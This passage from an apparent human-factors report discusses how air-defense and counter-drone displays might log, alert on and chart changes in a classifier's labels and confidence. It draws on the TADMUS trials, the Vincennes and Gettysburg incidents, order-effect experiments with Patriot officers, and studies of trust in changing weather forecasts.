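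Labels can change more often than the assumed two times a minute. Even with hysteresis, the traffic-sign system that Mishra and colleagues built changed each sign's label about 12 times a minute, at 30 frames a second. Twenty such tracks would produce 240 rows a minute.

Software can filter these changes, and St. John and Smallman recommend simple rules, or "trip wires", that flag changes for the operator to examine. But even a good filter passes many unimportant changes when they greatly outnumber the important ones. Suppose one of the 40 changes each minute is important, and the filter passes 95 percent of important changes and 5 percent of unimportant ones. The log would gain about three rows a minute, which is manageable, but two of the three would be unimportant. None of the experiments with CHEX or the tones included errors of this kind.

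### Which changes deserve a row or an alert

The most useful test for deciding how to handle a change is whether it could alter what the crew should do. The system should store every change for later analysis, put a small share in the log, and interrupt the operator for very few. The table applies this approach to a counter-drone or air-defense display. Its rules are a proposal that draws on the experiments, none of which tested them on a classifier's labels.

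| Change | Row in the log | Alert |
|---|---|---|
| One frame's label differs from the track-level label | No | No |
| The track-level label alternates between two classes | One row, with a running count | No, unless the object is close and one of the classes would call for action |
| "Aircraft" becomes "fighter" | Yes, if the crew would treat a fighter differently | Rarely |
| "Bird" becomes "drone", or the reverse, and stays | Yes | If the object is close or approaching |
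| The identification moves toward or away from "hostile" | Yes | If the crew could soon fire on the track, or already has |
| A sensor behind the label fails, or two sensors start to disagree | Yes | If the crew is about to act on that label |
| A possible track swap, or a new track number | Yes | If the crew is about to act on that track |

Combining each run of alternating labels into one row reduces the number of log rows the most. A row such as "Track 212: bird/drone, 9 changes since 14:02" replaces nine rows and also shows the operator that the label is unstable. If all 20 tracks were alternating, the log would hold 20 rows that update in place, instead of gaining 40 rows a minute.

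Waiting to see whether a new label lasts also removes many rows, but it delays notice of the change. An aircraft flying at 250 meters per second covers 1.25 kilometers during a five-second wait, so the wait should be shorter for close or fast objects. For a radar that updates every ten seconds, the wait has to be counted in updates instead of seconds.

Alerts should announce changes toward "friendly" as well as toward "hostile". The tones in the frigate simulation sounded only when an aircraft became hostile, which suited a game where the danger was missing an attacker. In the Gettysburg shoot-down, the useful change was that friendly symbols had appeared on what others had identified as a cruise missile. A system that announced only changes toward "hostile" would not alert its crew to reasons to stop an attack.

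A change log needs to record changes in the evidence even when the label stays the same. According to published accounts, a log of labels alone would have shown no change at the Patriot battery and would have omitted the IFF fault on the Gettysburg.

Each row should give the old label, the new one, the time and the source, because people who knew only that something had changed guessed wrong so often. Listing the newest changes first makes sense while the operator is watching, but someone returning from an interruption needs the most urgent unread changes at the top. Vallières and colleagues suggest ranking entries by importance, but warn that the ranking will sometimes be wrong and that operators may rely on it too much. A line such as "37 minor changes hidden" that opens the full list would at least show that entries had been filtered out.

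The few changes that can't wait are probably best announced on the track's own symbol, together with a sound. Vallières and colleagues' table failed because busy operators keep their eyes on the map, so they recommend testing notices on the radar. St. John and Smallman reached a similar view from a task in which people supervised a mission and received messages from their team. Those returning from an interruption did better when new messages appeared directly on the map and older ones stayed hidden until they asked for them.

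## Timelines and confidence trends for judging a classification

An operator who sees a label change from "drone" to "bird" has to decide which label to believe. The answer depends on how long each label lasted, which sensors supported it, and what else happened to the track around the time of the change. A timeline shows these facts together for one track, whereas a log spreads them over several rows, mixed with rows about other aircraft.

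### One track over 60 seconds

A timeline runs from left to right and ends at the present. The top row shows the combined label as a series of colored blocks, and each sensor has its own row underneath. A line shows how the confidence has changed. Marks show possible track swaps, sensor dropouts and any label that a person set.

In the invented example below, an airfield's camera and radar follow a small object near a flock of gulls. Each sensor's row gives its label and probability for the latest ten seconds. Software multiplies the two probabilities, assumes drones and birds are equally common, and shows a label only if its probability reaches 0.75.

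| | 10 s | 20 s | 30 s | 40 s | 50 s | 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined label | Drone | Drone | Drone | Unknown | Bird | Bird |
| Probability of drone | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Camera | Drone 0.70 | Drone 0.80 | No view | Bird 0.60 | Bird 0.65 | Bird 0.65 |
| Radar | Drone 0.80 | Drone 0.80 | Drone 0.80 | Out | Out | Out |
| Marks | | | | Possible swap at 34 s; radar lost at 36 s | Operator set "bird" at 47 s | |

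At 60 seconds, the symbol on the map is labeled "bird". The timeline shows that a person chose this label 13 seconds earlier, when the radar was out and the camera data only slightly favored "bird". For the first half-minute, the sensor data had indicated a drone, and then the track passed close to another track.

The right label depends on whether the tracks swapped. If this track moved from the drone to a gull, the earlier reports describe a different object, and the camera's 65 percent for "bird" is the best estimate. The crew should then look for the drone under a neighboring track number. If there was no swap, the radar's last report still counts. Multiplying its odds of 4 to 1 for drone by the camera's 35 to 65 gives about 2.2 to 1, or 68 percent for drone, even without counting the camera's earlier reports. The timeline can't settle which of these happened, but unlike the map symbol,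 it gives the operator a reason to check and shows what to check.

The confidence line should follow one class throughout. The probability of a drone fell from 0.94 to 0.35, but a line that followed whichever class was leading would run 0.90, 0.94, 0.80, 0.60, 0.65, 0.65, which looks like a modest loss of confidence. The line should also break at 34 seconds, because an unbroken line would suggest that a single object had come to look less like a drone.

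### The Navy's display after the Vincennes

The US Navy started its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress program in response to the Vincennes shoot-down. One product was a decision support system for a ship's captain and tactical action officer, the officer who directs the ship's weapons and sensors under the captain. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes its design and a trial of an earlier version.

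In crowded scenarios tested with the Navy's existing displays, experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, misremembered whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and attached past events to the wrong track. Some also kept their first assessment of a track for the whole scenario, whatever new information arrived. An on-screen record should help with the memory lapses, but it's less clear that it would help an officer who sees the new information and discounts it.

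The system's track profile window plots an aircraft's altitude against its distance from the ship. It draws the path flown so far and replays it whenever an officer selects the track. It also outlines where the aircraft could hit the ship and where the ship could hit the aircraft. Elsewhere on the screen, an arrow shows whether the altitude is rising, steady or falling. Officers using the older displays had to work out the altitude trend from successive readings, which the Vincennes crew failed to do.

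An earlier design plotted altitude, speed and range over the previous 12 minutes. Its scales did not adjust to the data (Rummel, 1995, *Subjective Evaluation of Human-Computer Interface Options for a Tactical Decision Support System*), and the altitude scale ran from zero to 40,000 feet. Iran Air Flight 655 climbed about 1,600 feet a minute, so two minutes of its climb would have raised the line by 8 percent of the graph's height. A crew could see that rise if they looked carefully, but they would be much less likely to misread an arrow.

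Another window, "basis for assessment", focuses more on the weight of the evidence than on its history. It lists the evidence for and against treating a track as a threat, what is unknown, and what an officer has to assume. For example, to accept that an aircraft is a threat, an officer may have to assume that it carries a weapon, which the ship could send a friendly aircraft to check.

Officers probably need such a list only occasionally. Morrison and colleagues cite an analysis in which 87 percent of the exchanges officers used to assess a situation involved matching events to a familiar pattern, and 12 percent involved building an explanation for something unfamiliar.

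### The trial with eight crews

Eight teams of experienced officers tested the system in a simulator in San Diego. Each team played four peacekeeping scenarios, two with the existing displays alone and two with the new system added. The scenarios had many ambiguous aircraft and gave the teams little time. At set points, the researchers asked the teams which tracks mattered most and compared their answers with those of five independent experts.

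Teams using the system named significantly more of the critical tracks at the early and middle points, but not at the late point, perhaps because the dangerous aircraft had become obvious by then. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, and they spent less time telling each other sensor readings. The system did not change how many aircraft they warned or pointed a fire-control radar at.

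Observers who checked once a minute found the officers attending to the display 66 percent of the time. That was far more attention than students gave the CHEX table in the busy frigate simulation, though the two studies measured attention differently. Officers rated the system's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7. They found the windows that were mostly text, especially the list of alerts, harder to use than the graphical ones.

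This is encouraging evidence for the system as a whole, from the right kind of participants. But Morrison and colleagues lacked the resources to test each window separately, and the track history was only one of seven. Another ranked tracks by priority, which could by itself have helped teams name the critical ones. A third reminded officers which responses were due, which could explain the timelier defensive actions.

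The trial also doesn't show that the system prevents mistaken attacks on friendly or civilian aircraft. Officers thought the evidence window would help with this, but the reported results contain no count of such attacks. The trial didn't test a history of machine classifications either. The system computed a threat assessment for each track, but the history it plotted showed the aircraft's movement. Applying the result to class labels therefore requires a fairly large inference. An officer can often see what a climb means, but a switch from "bird" to "drone" could be caused by the object, the sensor or the tracker.

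### What officers asked for

Later work on the evidence window came much closer to a classification timeline. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) proposed a small window that opens when an operator selects a track. It shows how the computer's threat rating has changed over time and lists any earlier track numbers the aircraft has had. An earlier version showed only the current rating, and experienced air-defense officers who saw it asked for both histories. The list of track numbers directly addresses the confusion on the Vincennes over the reused number 4474.

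The officers' request is a good reason to build and test such a window, but it isn't evidence that the window improves judgment. People in the earlier replay experiment liked a button even though it slowed them down. Liebhaber and Feher acknowledge that their research program did not study history.

The line would also be only as accurate as the ratings it plots. The algorithm's ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with those of 17 experienced officers, so each accounts for about half of the variation in the other. Agreement with officers is a limited test, since the officers could be wrong.

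In the program's research, officers started with a guess about the type of aircraft, such as an airliner, and then checked 6 to 13 of 18 possible cues in a fairly fixed order. When a cue didn't fit, the researchers found no sign that officers switched to another type. In about 36 percent of such cases, the officers supplied an explanation that reconciled the odd reading with their first guess. This matters for timeline design because an officer who reasons this way could explain away every contradiction a timeline shows.

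### Confidence that moves during a decision

The best experimental support for a confidence trend comes from aviation. A pilot who knows only that a decision aid is right 80 percent of the time can't tell whether it is wrong this time. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) tested whether showing pilots continually updated confidence would help. The aid used a neural network to help pilots detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Ice on the wings can require the opposite response to ice on the tail.

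Thirty instructor pilots flew approaches in a simulator with an automated aid. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, and the other half also saw its confidence as it changed. The second group had fewer stalls caused by ice and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

This experiment is more relevant than most because the machine's classification changed while a person was relying on it. But the aid classified a condition of the pilot's own aircraft, not a tracked object, so association errors could not occur. The pilots could also tell from how the aircraft handled whether their response was working, whereas a missile crew gets no such feedback until after it fires.

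The comparison does not show how much the past values contributed. The other pilots were given no case-by-case confidence, so the current value alone might account for the whole benefit. Testing the trend itself would require giving one group only the current confidence and the other group the current confidence with its history.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control* describes two ways of showing the uncertainty of machine-generated target identities on a tactical map. One uses a text label, and the other uses a dot that shows more information when the user hovers over it. Neither design shows how the software's classification has changed.

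### The same evidence in a different order

Under Bayes' theorem, the order in which reports about an object arrive does not affect the final probability. If one report multiplies the odds that an aircraft is hostile by four and another divides them by four, the odds return to their starting value whichever report comes first.

People may not combine evidence this way. An officer might start with a 50 percent estimate that an aircraft is hostile and, after each report, move halfway toward the figure that report alone would suggest. If the first report suggests 80 percent and the second 20 percent, the officer goes to 65 and then to 42.5. In the opposite order, the officer goes to 35 and then to 57.5. If the rule is to treat anything above 50 percent as hostile, then after both reports the officer treats the aircraft as hostile only if the 80 percent report came second.

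The order in which information arrives can affect the judgments of experienced crews. *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (Adelman and Bresnick, 1995) reports an experiment with Patriot officers on Army simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, the officers identified aircraft differently and made different engagement decisions when the same information came in a different order. According to Liebhaber and Feher, Perrin and colleagues (2001) found that order also affected the judgments of US Navy air-defense officers.

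The latest report does not always determine how an operator judges a track. Adelman's *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing* describes research with Patriot crews in which officers kept their first impression if they could explain the latest information away; otherwise, the latest information dominated. For example, an officer who has accepted an aircraft as a friend might suppose, when it leaves the safe corridor, that it is damaged and taking the shortest way home. Two-person teams showed the same kinds of effect as individuals, so adding a second person does not reliably prevent them.

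These experiments are relevant because they used simulated tracks, but they varied the order of information about an aircraft, not the order of a classifier's labels. They also don't show how a timeline would affect the bias. A timeline might reduce the bias by showing early and late evidence together, so the officer wouldn't have to remember the early part. It might also preserve the bias, because most people will read the timeline from left to right, and a long first block of "hostile" makes a strong first impression. Adelman and Bresnick proposed testing a different display next.

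A sensible precaution is to show, beside the timeline, a short list of evidence for and against the current label, ordered by importance instead of time. The timeline is still necessary because the list would not show the sequence of labels, which can reveal a track swap.

### Whether visible changes cost trust

Designers may worry that operators will stop trusting a classifier if they see how often its classifications change. Research on weather forecasts offers some evidence. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* describes three experiments that Burgeno and Joslyn ran in 2020, in which students advised schools whether to close for snow. The students saw forecasts made two days and one day ahead, decided, learned how much snow fell, and rated their trust from 1 to 6.

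| Experiment | Students analyzed | Forecast unchanged | Forecast changed | Forecast right | Forecast wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 363 | 3.21 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 162 | 3.32 | 3.12 | 3.42 | 3.03 |
| 3 | 158 | 3.40 | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.00 |

Changing the forecast reduced trust somewhat, but being wrong reduced it more. In the first two experiments, students trusted a forecast that changed and proved right significantly more than one that stayed the same and proved wrong. In the third, the difference was too small to be sure of. Changing the forecast also reduced trust most in the third experiment, the only one in which every change crossed the six-inch threshold for closing schools. People may mind a change more when it reverses what they should do. If so, a switch from "bird" to "drone" would reduce an operator's trust more than one from "fighter" to "aircraft".

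The changes also affected decisions. In the second experiment, when the final forecast was four inches, students advised closing 23 percent of the time if the forecast had changed and 9 percent if it hadn't. The earlier forecasts also averaged four inches, so averaging the forecasts wouldn't explain the difference. The students seem to have read the change as a sign of uncertainty and chosen the cautious option, which for a school is closing. On a warship, caution could mean holding fire to protect a possible airliner or firing to protect the crew, so a display that makes people more cautious would not necessarily make them less likely to shoot.

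With realistic forecasts, larger changes went with slightly more trust instead of less. In *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2023) gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts based on records of a real snowstorm. Each extra inch of difference between the two forecasts reduced the odds of a lower trust rating by 7 or 8 percent, while each inch of error raised them by about 15 percent. The positive effect was stronger for students who also saw the probability of six inches or more. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that the changes may have alerted students to real uncertainty. Because the two papers found opposite effects, it's hard to predict even whether changes shown on a new kind of display would raise or lower trust.

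Disagreement between sources seems to do little harm. Su, Burgeno and Joslyn (*The Effects of Consistency among Simultaneous Forecasts on Weather-Related Decisions*, 2021) showed 349 students forecasts from two providers at once. Disagreement did not significantly reduce trust, whereas a wrong forecast reduced it from 3.51 to 2.40. Students used both forecasts in their own estimates. When the two differed, they expected a wider range of outcomes and made more cautious decisions. This mildly supports giving each sensor its own row instead of hiding disagreement in a fused label.

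None of these experiments involved a machine classification or a tracked object, and they differ from that setting in two ways that limit what they can show. First, the students learned the true snowfall within moments of each decision, while a crew may never learn what an object was. Second, a later forecast is usually better than an earlier one because the event is closer, so the students in the first experiment were sensible to give the second forecast about seven times the weight of the first. The latest label in a flicker is no better than the one before it, so an operator would be wrong to favor it in the same way.

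### How much to draw, and when

The time window should be long enough to include whatever could change the crew's mind. The right length depends on the object's speed and how often the sensor updates. In 60 seconds, an aircraft flying at 250 meters per second covers 15 kilometers, while a ship moving at 8 meters per second covers less than half a kilometer. In the same time, a camera running at ten frames a second produces 600 labels, while a radar that updates every ten seconds produces six, which is too few to tell a trend from chance.

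A reasonable default would be to show the last two minutes for drones and fast aircraft, and something like the Navy's 12 minutes for ships. But any fixed window can hide useful history. The jets that the Gettysburg attacked had been flying for much longer than two minutes, and the older part of their record could have been the most useful. The display could compress older history into a narrow strip at the left, and keep the first label, the longest-lasting label and the most recent possible swap visible however old they are.

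The combined row should show smoothed labels, because 600 raw labels on a strip 300 pixels wide would be unreadable at two per pixel. But smoothing delays label changes, so a swap at 34 seconds might not produce a new label until 45 seconds, and the reader might not connect the two. A thin band under each sensor's label can make the connection clear by showing the share of each second's raw outputs that supported the leading class. The band would change at 34 seconds, directly above the swap mark.

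Software sometimes changes earlier results, for example by reassigning a past detection to another track. The timeline should then keep the label the crew saw at the time and add a mark for the correction. If the software silently redrew the earlier blocks, an officer who remembered seeing "drone" would find no record of that label.

There is a case for labeling the confidence line with words instead of numbers. The officers who advised Liebhaber and Feher preferred "high", "medium" and "low" because they thought a number implied more precision than a threat rating has. But three levels can hide a large change. If "high" covers everything above 0.75, for example, a fall from 0.94 to 0.76 doesn't show. Liebhaber and Feher's window used the three words but plotted seven levels, which keeps the trend visible without decimals.

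By default, the map should probably show very little of this. Beside the current label, it needs the label's age and a small mark if the track has a possible swap, a lost sensor or a label set by hand. The full timeline should open when the operator selects the track, without a further step, because an operator with a minute to decide may not take one. Bertuccelli (2004), in *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student presentation, notes that Patriot crews could already ask the system for an unknown aircraft's flight history. The Navy's system avoided the extra step by drawing the history as soon as an officer selected a track. Drawing the complete line at once would be better than replaying it, since a replay makes the operator wait for the part that matters.

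The time axis should show ages, such as "30 seconds ago". The Navy's designers did this for alerts because officers cared about an alert's age, not its clock time. The stored record must still include clock times so that two ships can match their entries.

### What the next watch should see

An officer who takes over a watch hasn't seen the labels change and can't study 300 timelines. It helps to start with a short list of tracks whose current labels would mislead someone who saw nothing else. The list would include tracks with a label set by hand, a lasting change of class, an unresolved conflict between sensors or a possible swap. Sensor faults, such as the IFF fault on the Gettysburg, should come first, because one fault can affect every track on the screen.

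The entry for the invented track might read: "Track 212, bird, set by operator 13 seconds ago. Drone on camera and radar until a possible swap. Radar out. Drone not found since." From this, the new officer can see that a drone may be nearby without a track, which is more urgent than Track 212's class.

The entry's wording could still create an order effect. An officer who reads "bird" first may explain the rest away, so the entry might work better if it began with the missing drone. Labels set by hand need particular care, because the new watch may not know why the previous watch chose them. The system could ask the incoming officer to confirm each of these labels, and return the track to the software's label if nobody does. For track 212, that label would be "unknown", since the camera's 65 percent for "bird" is below the threshold.
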